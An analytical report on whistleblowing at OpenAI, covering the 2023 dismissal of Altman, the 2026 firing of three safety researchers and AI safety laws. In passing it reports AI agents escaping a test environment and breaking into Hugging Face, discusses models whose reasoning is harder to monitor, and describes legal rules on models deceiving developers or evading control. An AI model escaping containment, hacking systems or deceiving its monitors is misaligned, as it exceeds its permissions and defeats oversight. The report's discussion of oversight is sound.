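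The third claim concerns GPT-4 Turbo, a 2023 model. Murati testified that Altman had falsely told her that OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the safety board (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*). She had checked with Jason Kwon, the executive whose opinion was at issue.

Musk's lawyers went further and contended that Altman released GPT-4 Turbo without any safety review. David Schizer, a governance expert whom they paid $1,500 an hour, told the jury that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). But the lawyers had asked Schizer to assume the facts on which he gave his opinion. Sutskever, whose memo had a section on the episode, admitted that he didn't know whether the model had gone through the safety board or whether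 Altman had opposed sending it there. Murati's testimony is good evidence that Altman misstated a colleague's opinion to her, but it doesn't show that GPT-4 Turbo was released without a safety review.

Altman told the court that he disagreed with witnesses who had portrayed him as dishonest, according to Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*. "I was not trying to deceive the board," he testified, as quoted in California Insider's *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk*, and he attributed his dismissal to misunderstandings.

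The witnesses against him had their own interests. Murati and Sutskever both now run AI companies that compete with OpenAI. But Sutskever also had some reason to be lenient toward OpenAI, because he still had a financial interest in it when he testified and thought it was probably paying his lawyers. He wrote his memo before the lawsuit and before either new company existed, which makes it harder to dismiss as a competitor's attack.

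### What the board checked

The directors appear to have checked very little of the memo. In it, Sutskever had suggested that they talk to particular colleagues, including Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder, but he did not know whether anyone had. He had not contacted several of the people he named as witnesses, and he recalled no discussion with other directors about contacting them. When OpenAI's lawyer asked why, he said it had not occurred to him and he had fully believed Murati.

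Some of the material was hearsay. Sutskever wrote that Altman had been pushed out of Y Combinator, a start-up investor he used to run, for similar behaviour. Brad Lightcap, another OpenAI executive, had apparently told Murati this, Murati told Sutskever, and Sutskever told the directors. If each retelling had a 20% chance of changing the meaning (an invented figure), the chance that Lightcap's meaning reached the directors intact would be 0.8³, or about 51%. Had the directors spoken to Lightcap themselves, they would have removed two of the three steps. Screenshots are better evidence, but whoever selects them can leave out the messages that would explain them.

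Sutskever has since changed his mind about the method. He testified that secondhand knowledge is "an invitation for further investigation", but said he had learned no facts that changed his view of the safety-board episode.

Sutskever, who had written the case for dismissing Altman, also helped to decide it. A majority of the six directors was four, and exactly four signed the document dismissing Altman, so the dismissal depended on Sutskever's vote. If the rules allowed it, it would have been fairer for Altman, Brockman and Sutskever all to stand aside and leave the decision to the three outside directors.

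### From dismissal to return

The four directors signed the document on 16 November and named Murati interim chief executive. The next day they removed Brockman as a director and announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board, but gave no examples. Altman later called his removal an "incredible betrayal" and said the board had offered little justification, according to Quartz (2026).

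Sutskever had not expected employees to feel strongly either way. But OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner replying that it could be consistent. That position is coherent for a charity worried about dangerous technology, but it was unlikely to reassure employees.

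Microsoft, which had invested about $13 billion by Altman's account, had an interest in keeping OpenAI's leaders and researchers together. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, backed Altman and offered to hire all of OpenAI's employees to work under Altman at Microsoft. The offer gave the staff much more leverage, because they could resign and still have a job. More than 750 of them signed a letter that complained about the board's process and threatened to move to Microsoft. Some may also have worried about the value of their shares, though Sutskever said he had not been concerned about his.

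Murati was the first to sign the letter. Sutskever also signed it, and testified that he was trying to save the company. Murati said that OpenAI had been at "catastrophic risk of falling apart" and that the board had not followed a transparent process or one "that could be trusted". Over 14 hours from the Sunday evening, Murati, whom the board had chosen as interim chief executive, exchanged 78 text messages with Altman, whom it had just dismissed.

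The directors had explained themselves to Murati, who told Altman by text that they had taken her through "all the reasons". They did not give the staff the same explanation, probably in part because they could hardly describe the evidence without exposing the people who had supplied it. Murati could have spoken up herself, but Toner testified that Murati seemed "totally uninterested" in telling her team how much her own conversations with the directors had mattered. According to Toner, Murati wanted the board to legitimise the decision and did not see that this depended on her own support.

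The directors also came under pressure. *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced* (Robison, 2023) reports that Toner later said a company lawyer had used an "intimidation" tactic on her. She first gave a detailed public account of the reasons for the dismissal in May 2024 (Fortune, 2024), long after the argument inside the company had ended.

That weekend the directors also discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic, a competitor founded by former OpenAI staff, which would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge. Sutskever opposed the merger and thought Toner was the director who most supported it. The talks soon ended because of practical obstacles. OpenAI's lawyer asked Sutskever about Toner's connections to people close to Anthropic, presumably to suggest that she was not neutral. Sutskever said the talks took place after the dismissal and did not know which side had started them,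 so they are weak evidence of a motive for the dismissal.

On 21 November the board agreed to rehire Altman. One of his conditions was that the old board be replaced by a "stable" one that "would work with me", according to a later report in The Mendocino Voice (2026). Toner and McCauley left the board, while D'Angelo stayed. Sutskever resigned from the company around May 2024, and testified that he had a new idea that suited a new company better.

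### The WilmerHale review

The new board appointed two of its members, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, to oversee an inquiry, and in December 2023 they hired the law firm WilmerHale. Its lawyers conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary of their findings in March 2024.

WilmerHale found that the old board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". The directors had acted on a shortened timetable. They had not warned important stakeholders, made a full inquiry or let Altman answer their concerns. They had expected his dismissal to ease the company's management problems and had not foreseen the upheaval. Taylor told reporters that the review also concluded that the directors had acted in good faith, according to OODAloop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024).

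The review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, or OpenAI's finances. That finding is hard to reconcile with the claims about the safety board unless one distinguishes between a dangerous product and a chief executive who gives false information about a safety review. Toner's testimony fits that distinction. She listed Altman's honesty, his resistance to oversight, his manipulation of board processes and the two managers' concerns, and said that no single event caused the dismissal.

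OpenAI never published the full report. The summary shows that the directors stopped trusting Altman, but it contains no finding on any particular allegation, so the public can't tell from it whether they had good reason to. Zilis testified that her biggest worry was that, in her view, the firm had not told the public what really happened. Companies have reasons to keep such reports private, since witnesses speak more freely in confidence and a published report can be used in lawsuits. But OpenAI could have stated whether each main allegation was true without naming anyone. By contrast, the British regulators' notices on the chief executive of Barclays gave a detailed, dated account of what he had done.

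Critics can also question the review because the committee that commissioned it was formed as part of Altman's return, and might have been reluctant to find that he should not have returned. Musk's lawyer showed the court texts between Altman, Nadella and Taylor from the weekend after the dismissal, according to *Elon Musk Had ‘Hair-Raising’ Idea of Passing OpenAI On to His Kids*. The committee's origin is a reason for doubt but does not show bias, and Sutskever said he knew of no reason to question Taylor's or Summers's independence.

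After the review, Altman returned to the board and three new directors joined it. OpenAI adopted new governance guidelines, strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy and created an anonymous whistleblower hotline for employees and contractors. Its announcement did not say who would receive complaints about the chief executive. At listed American companies, the audit committee receives accounting complaints. Sutskever could already reach the directors without a hotline, but one might have helped them by giving colleagues other than Murati a way to confirm or contradict his memo.

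### What the testimony changed

Before the lawsuit, the public knew that the directors distrusted Altman, but most of the details came from journalists' unnamed sources. Sutskever and Murati have now confirmed under oath that they made serious complaints about him, and McCauley testified that the directors had "real doubts" that they could trust what he told them. This testimony makes it much harder to explain the dismissal as a whim of the outside directors. But Sutskever's deposition also damaged the board's case, because it showed that much of his memo came from one person and that he had checked little of it.

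On 18 May 2026 an advisory jury sided with OpenAI, and the judge accepted its verdict and dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. Those claims were about the charity's purpose and money, so the court did not have to decide whether Altman had misled the directors in 2023.

### Too little power or too little process?

Altman's critics can argue that the directors had a sound report but lacked the power to act on it. They had the legal authority, but the company could not run without its staff or Microsoft's computers. Zilis recalled Nadella saying that Microsoft was "below them, above them, around them". The structure has not obviously become stronger since. At the trial, Musk's lawyer pointed out that Altman was chief executive of both the charity and the business it oversees, and asked whether Altman could fire himself. Altman said he had "no present intent of doing so".

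Altman's defenders can reply that the directors acted on one-sided evidence without a fair process. The WilmerHale findings support this, as does Sutskever, who called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience.

Murati and Sutskever, who made the complaint, both knew the evidence and both ended up supporting Altman's return. Murati objected to the directors' process, so their lack of power was not the only problem. But process was not the only problem either, since Sutskever had to reverse himself to save the company. Process matters more to a board facing a similar report, because the board can improve it before acting but can do little about a large investor. The memo justified an urgent inquiry, but not yet a dismissal that the directors would have to defend to hundreds of angry employees within days.

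An inquiry would have risked tipping Altman off, as Sutskever feared. If the directors had first interviewed six of his colleagues, and each had a 10% chance of telling him (another invented number), the chance of him finding out would have been 1 − 0.9⁶, or 47%. The directors could have avoided most of this risk by having an outside law firm copy the relevant messages and the safety board's records, then putting Altman on paid leave and starting the interviews the same day. WorldCom's directors heard their finance chief's defence before they dismissed him. Altman's staff might have revolted over his leave too, and Nadella could have made the same offer. But the directors would have been asking staff to wait a few weeks for an answer rather than accept one without the evidence.

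## OpenAI, 2024 to 2026: confidentiality rules, dismissals and contact with outside safety groups

Ilya Sutskever could report Sam Altman directly to his fellow directors. Most OpenAI employees don't have that option, and since 2024 several have disagreed with the company over whom they may tell about safety and security problems. None of them is known to have accused an executive of stealing model weights or faking a test, but an employee who suspected that would have to follow the same confidentiality rules and rely on the same hotlines and investigators.

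### Exit agreements and the "Right to Warn"

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it, and its documents allowed it to cancel the equity they had already earned (vested equity) if they refused. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, refused when he left in April. He had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly as it neared human-level AI, and said he had given up his equity to stay free to criticise the company, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*.

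A threat like this can work even if the company never carries it out. Suppose a departing employee has $1 million in vested equity and puts the chance of losing it by speaking out at 5%. The expected loss is $50,000, with no personal gain to offset it. After the news site Vox revealed the terms, Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the clause. Vox then reported that his signature was on company documents that gave OpenAI such powers. OpenAI dropped the threat and released most former staff from their promises.

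In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter on the "right to warn", which VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety, call for right to warn* reprints. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws deal with illegal conduct, whereas many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They asked AI companies to:

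- stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risks
- create an anonymous way to take concerns to the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation
- let staff raise concerns publicly if they protect trade secrets
- not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed

A company would find the last request hardest to accept, because it lets the employee decide whether the other routes have failed. The signatories partly addressed this objection by agreeing that staff should first use an adequate anonymous process if one exists.

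### Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on the OpenAI team that studied how to control AI systems smarter than people. He says the company fired him partly because he had taken a security warning to the board.

A hacker broke into OpenAI in early 2023. According to Portfolio's *Hiába takargatták, fény derült az OpenAI kényes titkára* (2024), executives told staff and the board that April but did not tell the public or the FBI, because they believed the hacker had no link to a foreign government and had taken no customer data. Aschenbrenner wrote a memo arguing that OpenAI was doing too little to stop foreign spies from stealing its secrets. He says he sent it to some of the directors and that the personnel department formally warned him for doing so, an account thezvi discusses in *OpenAI #8*.

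Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reports that OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information. According to The Free Press Journal, Aschenbrenner replied that he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. He also says OpenAI told him the memo was a major reason it fired him instead of warning him again. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company appreciated the concerns he had raised and that they had not led to his departure.

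Both accounts could be partly true, since a company might fire someone for a real leak and still treat him more harshly because he had annoyed its executives. If OpenAI did warn him for sending the memo to directors, that was a mistake whatever he did later. The directors oversee the executives, and they can't do that well if staff need the executives' permission to write to them.

The security concerns in his memo also look better founded now. The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* reports that staff had complained to executives and the board since before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, and that anyone with access to the code could see technical details of many projects. In August 2026 an executive moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security work. None of this is evidence of why OpenAI fired him.

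Transformer counted eight people known for safety concerns who had recently left OpenAI by May 2024. Four of them had apparently not signed the staff letter demanding Altman's return, which about 95% of employees signed. If leaving were unrelated to signing, one would expect fewer than one non-signer among the eight. Six of the eight resigned, so the pattern mostly suggests that people who distrusted the leadership chose to leave.

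### How AI companies tell staff to raise concerns

OpenAI responded to the Right to Warn letter by citing its anonymous "integrity hotline" and its Safety and Security Committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). Board members led the committee, but Altman sat on it until September 2024, so at first it was poorly suited to handling complaints about him. A hotline has a similar weakness if the person who reads the messages works for the suspect.

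OpenAI later published a policy on raising concerns, in which it promises to respect employees' right to make legally protected disclosures. That promise is of limited use to someone who wants to consult an outside safety group, because the law probably doesn't protect such a conversation.

Anthropic's rule that a board member must receive complaints about its Responsible Scaling Officer is more specific, though it leaves out the chief executive.

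Google and Meta publish codes of conduct that encourage staff to report misconduct and forbid retaliation. Google DeepMind's parent company and Meta are listed in the United States, so their audit committees must accept anonymous complaints, but this requirement covers only accounting and auditing. xAI's 2025 risk framework mentions protection for staff who tell government agencies about imminent threats to public safety. That protection might not cover reports of an unannounced change to a model's instructions.

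Any of these companies could improve its policy by naming who receives complaints about each top executive, and who replaces that person if they are involved.

### The dismissals of 1 October 2026

Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni worked on AI safety at OpenAI and had publicly criticised the speed or direction of AI development. Wang promoted "pacing", or slowing the most advanced AI work so that safety research can catch up. Korbak and Balesni had jointly led a 2025 paper on the value of monitoring the reasoning that models write down before they answer. They wanted companies to agree not to build models that do most of their thinking without writing it down.

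OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model had moved a little in that direction. Ordinary language models pass information forward through their layers once for each piece of text they write. According to Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem*, Astra sends information from a later layer back to an earlier one, so it can do more thinking before it writes anything. A model that runs through 100 layers twice might reason nearly as well as one with 200 layers. OpenAI reported that Astra's reasoning was substantially harder to monitor. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied to critics that the depth of computation was still within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

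The design was therefore both a valuable trade secret and the subject of a safety concern. Anyone who discussed the concern in detail with an outsider risked giving away the secret.

On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, reported on the design, and within weeks OpenAI began looking for the source. The Wall Street Journal published the fullest account of this inquiry, which Hindustan Times republished as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Security staff called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Balesni said the investigators named Ryan Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see messages with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Greenblatt was then chief scientist at Redwood Research, an outside AI safety group.

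Some of the researchers had set their messages with Greenblatt to disappear. About a week after the phone checks, OpenAI called all three to separate meetings at 2 p.m. and fired them. They describe the reasons it gave them as follows:

| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the researcher | Researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR, a nonprofit evaluator, and his use of unapproved channels | Talking to METR was his job |
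| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He had permission and removed company secrets from what he shared |
| Wang | Repeatedly accessing an executive's email | OpenAI gave her access for recruiting and did not remove it when she asked; she opened one sensitive email by mistake and told the executive within minutes |

### What each side says

OpenAI first said that the three had mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures", according to The Standard. The company later told NPR that they had broken its policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, as KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports.

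On 9 October OpenAI's research leaders published a longer statement, which Financial Express reproduces. They said the inquiry had uncovered "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers had described. They denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns, and said OpenAI had never fired anyone for that and was very forgiving of good-faith mistakes. They did not say what the breach was, because OpenAI generally keeps employment matters private. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. She also said the company did not object to Wang's access to the inbox in itself. Presumably it objected to something Wang did with the access, but it has not said what.

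The researchers say they never shared confidential information with anyone outside OpenAI and were not The Information's source. Greenblatt also denies leaking confidential information to reporters. On 8 October the three researchers published a letter to board members and OpenAI's safety committees. They wrote that they had followed the company's norms at the time, and that Balesni had consulted his managers, board members and executives about his outside work. Korbak and Balesni said publicly that they believed OpenAI had fired them for their safety work. Korbak added that OpenAI gave him its reason only orally, with no details of what he had said or when.

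They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside safety assessors, keep its models' reasoning open to monitoring, and let its researchers talk to others in the field. They also wanted clear rules on how staff may work with outside groups, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with their recommendations.

Nobody has publicly shown that any of the three passed on a secret, or that OpenAI fired them for what they said about safety. Wiblin, a podcast host, argues that the reasons for firing them looked like pretexts because they were weak and different for each person. The differences alone are not very suspicious, since the three may have done different things. Simultaneous meetings can also be innocent, since they stop one suspect from warning the others.

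OpenAI's failure to give written reasons is harder to defend. Privacy might justify withholding details from the public, but not from the person concerned, and Balesni invited the company to write to the three directly. OpenAI could have named the rule each person broke, even if it feared that a letter would end up in court or on social media, or reveal how the investigators work.

In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, an opinion article in Fortune, Turner, Scorah and Koch (2026) side with the researchers. They argue that OpenAI has policed its safety staff but not its own behaviour, and point out that it disclosed several hacks by its AI agents only after outsiders had found them. That record is a good reason to want independent evidence for what OpenAI says, but it is not evidence of what the three researchers did.

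### When talking to an outsider is part of the job

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research examine internal records for six days, and Korbak was its main technical contact. METR hired Greenblatt as a contractor to help read the logs. For a time, therefore, Korbak was supposed to talk to Greenblatt, whom OpenAI would later suspect of leaking. Korbak says he did so both on OpenAI's internal Slack and on Signal.

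Using disappearing messages is weak evidence of whether someone is stealing information or carefully reporting a concern. Korbak calls them basic security practice, and they do protect a conversation if someone steals a phone. Sutskever used disappearing email to send his memo to OpenAI's directors. But disappearing messages would also hide a leak. If OpenAI wants a record of what its staff tell evaluators, it has to provide an approved channel that keeps one.

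Anthropic has a clearer rule for its arrangement with METR, whose staff are to have access similar to employees'. Anthropic has told its employees to share information with METR's staff except in listed categories, including model architectures. With a similar rule at OpenAI, Balesni would at least have known which details to leave out, but the exception for architectures would have covered the design that worried him. A company could reduce that problem by letting a few named evaluators study the architecture on the company's computers, under a confidentiality agreement.

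OpenAI has a reasonable objection to letting each employee decide what an outsider may see, because a well-meaning researcher can misjudge what a rival could work out from a detail. According to *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026), Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the legal research group LawAI, thinks the law probably shouldn't protect disclosures to private safety organisations. He had no firm opinion on whether these dismissals were right, because he didn't know what the three had shared.

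Even a justified dismissal can silence other staff if the company doesn't explain it. In the example at the start, which uses invented numbers, a senior insider's misuse had a 12% chance of leading to any action. If uncertainty about the rules cut a witness's chance of reporting from 50% to 30%, the chance of action would fall to about 7%. Korbak says former colleagues have told the three that they are now afraid to raise concerns or talk to third parties. This account is secondhand and comes from one side of the dispute, but the fear would be understandable.

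### After the dismissals

On 29 October, Representative Greg Casar and 19 other House Democrats sent Altman 11 sets of questions, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026). They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns. They wanted answers by 13 November, but no reply seems to have become public by early December.

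The lawmakers also cited a New York Times report that two other employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face hack, that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. If the report is accurate, the warning reached people with the power to act, and they put speed first. A rule that also sent such warnings to the board might have changed that, but a better hotline would not have.

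After the dismissals, OpenAI still agreed to some outside assessment, signing agreements with four assessors, including METR, on 16 November. The assessors have less access than the researchers wanted. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, describes short pilot projects with no access to Slack and limits on which staff the assessors may talk to. None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

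One of the assessors, Apollo Research, cannot publish something it learned from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may tell readers if OpenAI refuses to confirm a finding. The restriction has some merit, because an employee can be wrong. But if an engineer told Apollo that an executive had dropped a test, and no document recorded the decision, Apollo could publish the allegation only if OpenAI confirmed it, and the executive might have a say in whether it did.

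### The same search can find a thief or a whistleblower

OpenAI has good reason to watch its staff. On 13 October federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer, and prosecutors charged him with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. According to a court filing, he had also used an internal AI tool to search for documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. No court has yet decided whether he is guilty. A case like this would be much harder for a company to investigate if it kept no record of such searches.

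OpenAI also reportedly has a tool for tracing leaks. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT* describes a system with access to internal documents and employees' Slack messages and email. Security staff give it a news article, and it finds files or channels that contain the same information and shows who had access to them. It is unclear whether the system has ever caught a leaker.

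The system would work just as well for tracing an anonymous complaint. If an executive obtained a complaint about a suppressed safety evaluation, security staff could use the system to list everyone who had seen the results. The chief executive of Barclays had to rely on a postal investigation to look for the writer of a letter, and it failed to identify them.

Searches like these also tend to cast suspicion on people whose jobs involve outside contact. Suppose 200 employees opened a document that later leaked, and 20 of them regularly talk to safety groups. If there is a 50% chance that the leaker is among those 20, each of them has a 2.5% chance of being the leaker, compared with about 0.3% for each of the other 180. Investigators would be right to look at the 20 first, but each of them would still very likely be innocent. They are also the people most likely to notice and report a safety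 problem.

A company can keep the tool but have an independent director approve each search, after checking that the material was not a complaint to the board or a regulator. Personal phones need more care because they may hold messages to a lawyer, a journalist or a government agency. OpenAI only asked to see the phones, but an employee under suspicion may not feel able to refuse. An outside lawyer could examine the phone and give the company only the messages relevant to the suspected leak.

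### What an independent reviewer could settle

Much of the dispute about the three dismissals turns on facts that OpenAI's records should contain.

| Question | Evidence | Could a reviewer settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| Did Wang ask OpenAI to remove her access to the inbox? | Requests to the IT department | Almost certainly |
| What did she open, and did she forward anything? | Email logs | Probably, though not whether she described it to someone |
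| Did OpenAI let Balesni discuss his proposal with Greenblatt? | Messages from managers, interviews | Probably |
| Did anyone reveal secrets about Astra's design? | Documents sent, Slack records, surviving Signal messages | Perhaps not, if messages have disappeared |
| Did the researchers' views on safety influence the decision? | Messages among those who decided, treatment of other staff | Partly |

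How OpenAI treated other staff could be especially informative. Suppose it found that 12 people had used disappearing messages with outsiders, and fired only the three who had publicly criticised it. The chance of picking those three at random would be 1 in 220. The reviewer would still have to check whether the critics had discussed more sensitive subjects than the other nine. If OpenAI had also fired non-critics for the same conduct, its account would look much stronger.

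The reviewer should answer to directors who took no part in the dismissals, and should let employees give evidence in confidence. Transformer cites a Washington Post report that staff had no way to give evidence confidentially to the inquiry into Altman's conduct. That inquiry also published no findings on the individual allegations. This time the reviewer could publish a finding on each question in the table without describing Astra's design or naming witnesses.

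A review could also benefit OpenAI. If the researchers did commit a serious breach, a reviewer's confirmation would reassure the remaining staff far more than another company statement. If the Signal messages are gone and there is no other evidence of a leak, the reviewer should say that nobody can show a leak occurred.

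## Laws on reporting inside AI companies

OpenAI has its headquarters in California, where the state law SB 53 protects some staff of AI developers who report dangers to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. The law does not list private evaluators such as METR as recipients, so it probably would not have protected the conversations over which Tomek Korbak says he lost his job.

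California adopted SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Worker protection regulation in Act on frontier artificial intelligence models*. An analysis for the California Assembly lists Anthropic among the bill's supporters, alongside labour and AI safety groups. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it, and the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations opposed it unless legislators amended it.

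### Who can report under SB 53

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reprints the full text of the law, which applies to frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Later training counts towards the total, so a company that takes a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and adds 2 × 10²⁵ of its own would be covered. Most of the heavier duties apply only to large frontier developers, meaning those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

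SB 53's special protection for whistleblowers covers only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". That includes someone who runs safety evaluations or guards model weights, but probably not an engineer who keeps the computing cluster running, even though that engineer may be the first to notice an unlogged training run. Contractors are also excluded. At a hypothetical developer where 150 of 4,000 employees manage such risks, fewer than 4% would have the special protection. Other employees can still use California's general whistleblower law to report that the company has broken SB 53.

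A covered employee needs reasonable cause to believe one of two things. One is that the developer has violated the AI safety rules in SB 53. The other is that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a "catastrophic risk", which means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage to property. In that incident, a model must also have done one of the following:

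- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user

A corrupt executive's misuse of a model fits this definition poorly. Suppose a research chief secretly trains a model to obey only the chief, then has it steal from customers. The model is still under human oversight, because the chief controls it, so lawyers could disagree about whether it has evaded its developer's control.

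Covered employees will often find it easier to report a violation of the safety rules, because they do not have to argue that anyone might die. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company protects unreleased model weights from unauthorised changes or transfers by insiders as well as outsiders. An executive who gets round those protections may put the company in breach, which a covered employee can report.

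The company may not punish a covered employee for such a report or use a contract to prevent one. An employee who sues must first show that the report more likely than not contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by the stricter standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same without the report. A judge can order the company to stop the punishment while the case continues, and must consider whether the punishment would frighten other staff. An appeal doesn't suspend the order.

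### The anonymous channel and the accused officer

Large developers must also give covered employees a way to report anonymously inside the company. The employee needs only a good-faith belief that there is a danger or a violation. The company must update the employee every month on its investigation and any action it has taken in response. Monthly updates would have helped Steven Brabbs at WorldCom, who was still asking head office for an explanation six months after he first objected. They also put some pressure on the company, which has to write something each month even if it has done nothing.

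The company must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. If a covered employee has alleged wrongdoing by one of them, this duty "shall not apply with respect to that officer or director".

The wording resembles the American rule for national banks but is weaker. A national bank must not tell suspected directors about a report, whereas SB 53 only removes the company's duty to tell them. A chief executive accused in a complaint could ask the compliance office for it, and this clause would not stop the office from handing it over.

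The exception also depends on what the employee alleged. Suppose an engineer reports an unlogged training run without knowing who ordered it, and the investigator finds that the chief scientist, an officer of the company, did. The engineer accused nobody, so on a literal reading the company must still send its quarterly report to the chief scientist. SB 53 also does not prevent an accused officer from choosing the investigator. A company could close all these gaps with a short internal policy that sends any complaint about an executive straight to a named independent director.

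Anonymity has practical limits too. If only four people had access to the evaluation, a research chief who reads the complaint has a one-in-four chance of guessing the writer without investigating.

### When a theft of weights is an incident

A frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

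Accessing model weights, altering them or copying them out of the company without authorisation counts as a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". If a research chief sold a copy of the company's best model to a foreign government, this rule would not require the company to tell the state unless someone got hurt. By comparison, a national bank must report its president for taking $900.

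SB 53's whistleblower protections use a slightly broader definition, which adds damage to or loss of property. But that definition only helps determine which employees the law covers, so it doesn't widen the company's duty to report. A fall in the value of the company's shares doesn't count as property damage.

SB 53 requires developers to report deception by a model sooner than deception by a person. A developer must report a model that deceives it to get round its monitoring, even if nobody has been harmed, provided the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. If an executive got round the same monitoring in the same way, the developer would have to report it only after an injury or a catastrophe. Legislators were presumably thinking about models that escape control, and may have assumed that criminal law already dealt with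 people. But the state can do little to enforce criminal law while the only people who know about the crime work for the suspect.

Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation and apply only to large developers. For the smallest company in that group, $1 million is about 0.2% of a year's revenue. The penalties cover failing to report an incident, making a false statement about catastrophic risk, and breaching the company's own framework. They don't cover failing to set up the anonymous channel, so employees may have to sue over that themselves. From 1 January 2027, the attorney general and the Office of Emergency Services must each publish anonymised annual figures, which should be the first official public count of employees' reports and incidents.

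### New York, Illinois and the European Union

| | In force | Deadline for reporting an incident |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is at imminent risk |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 1 January 2027; audits from 2028 | 72 hours |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | 2025, for companies that sign | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |

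New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). In an article with the same title, Pozza, Scott and White note that the amendment aligned some key definitions with California's but kept the much shorter deadline of 72 hours. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will be able to write further rules. The department is a promising place for this work because it fined Barclays over its chief executive's search for a whistleblower.

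The amendment seems to have removed a useful provision. According to National Law Review, an earlier version treated the theft of weights as a safety incident in itself, along with any critical failure of the controls that limit who can modify a model. An unlogged training run might well have qualified. IRMI, a publisher of insurance guidance, reports that the final text uses California's term "critical safety incident". Under that term, a theft that injures nobody probably no longer counts. New York's attorney general enforces the law, and private individuals can't sue under it. National Law Review also mentions a ban on retaliation in the earlier version, but it is unclear whether the ban survived.

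Illinois adopted its law in July 2026. It was the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The 72-hour deadline appears in *Illinois Advances AI Safety Bill With New Oversight Requirements* (2026), which describes the bill as legislators passed it in May. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists stronger duties on internal whistleblowing among the law's distinctive features and says these duties apply from January 2027, a year before the audits. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

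The audits could matter more than the shorter deadline for detecting misuse by senior insiders. A 72-hour deadline does not help if nobody in the company admits that an incident has occurred. An auditor who compares the training logs with the bills for computing power might discover a run that a research chief had kept out of the logs, even if no colleague reported it.

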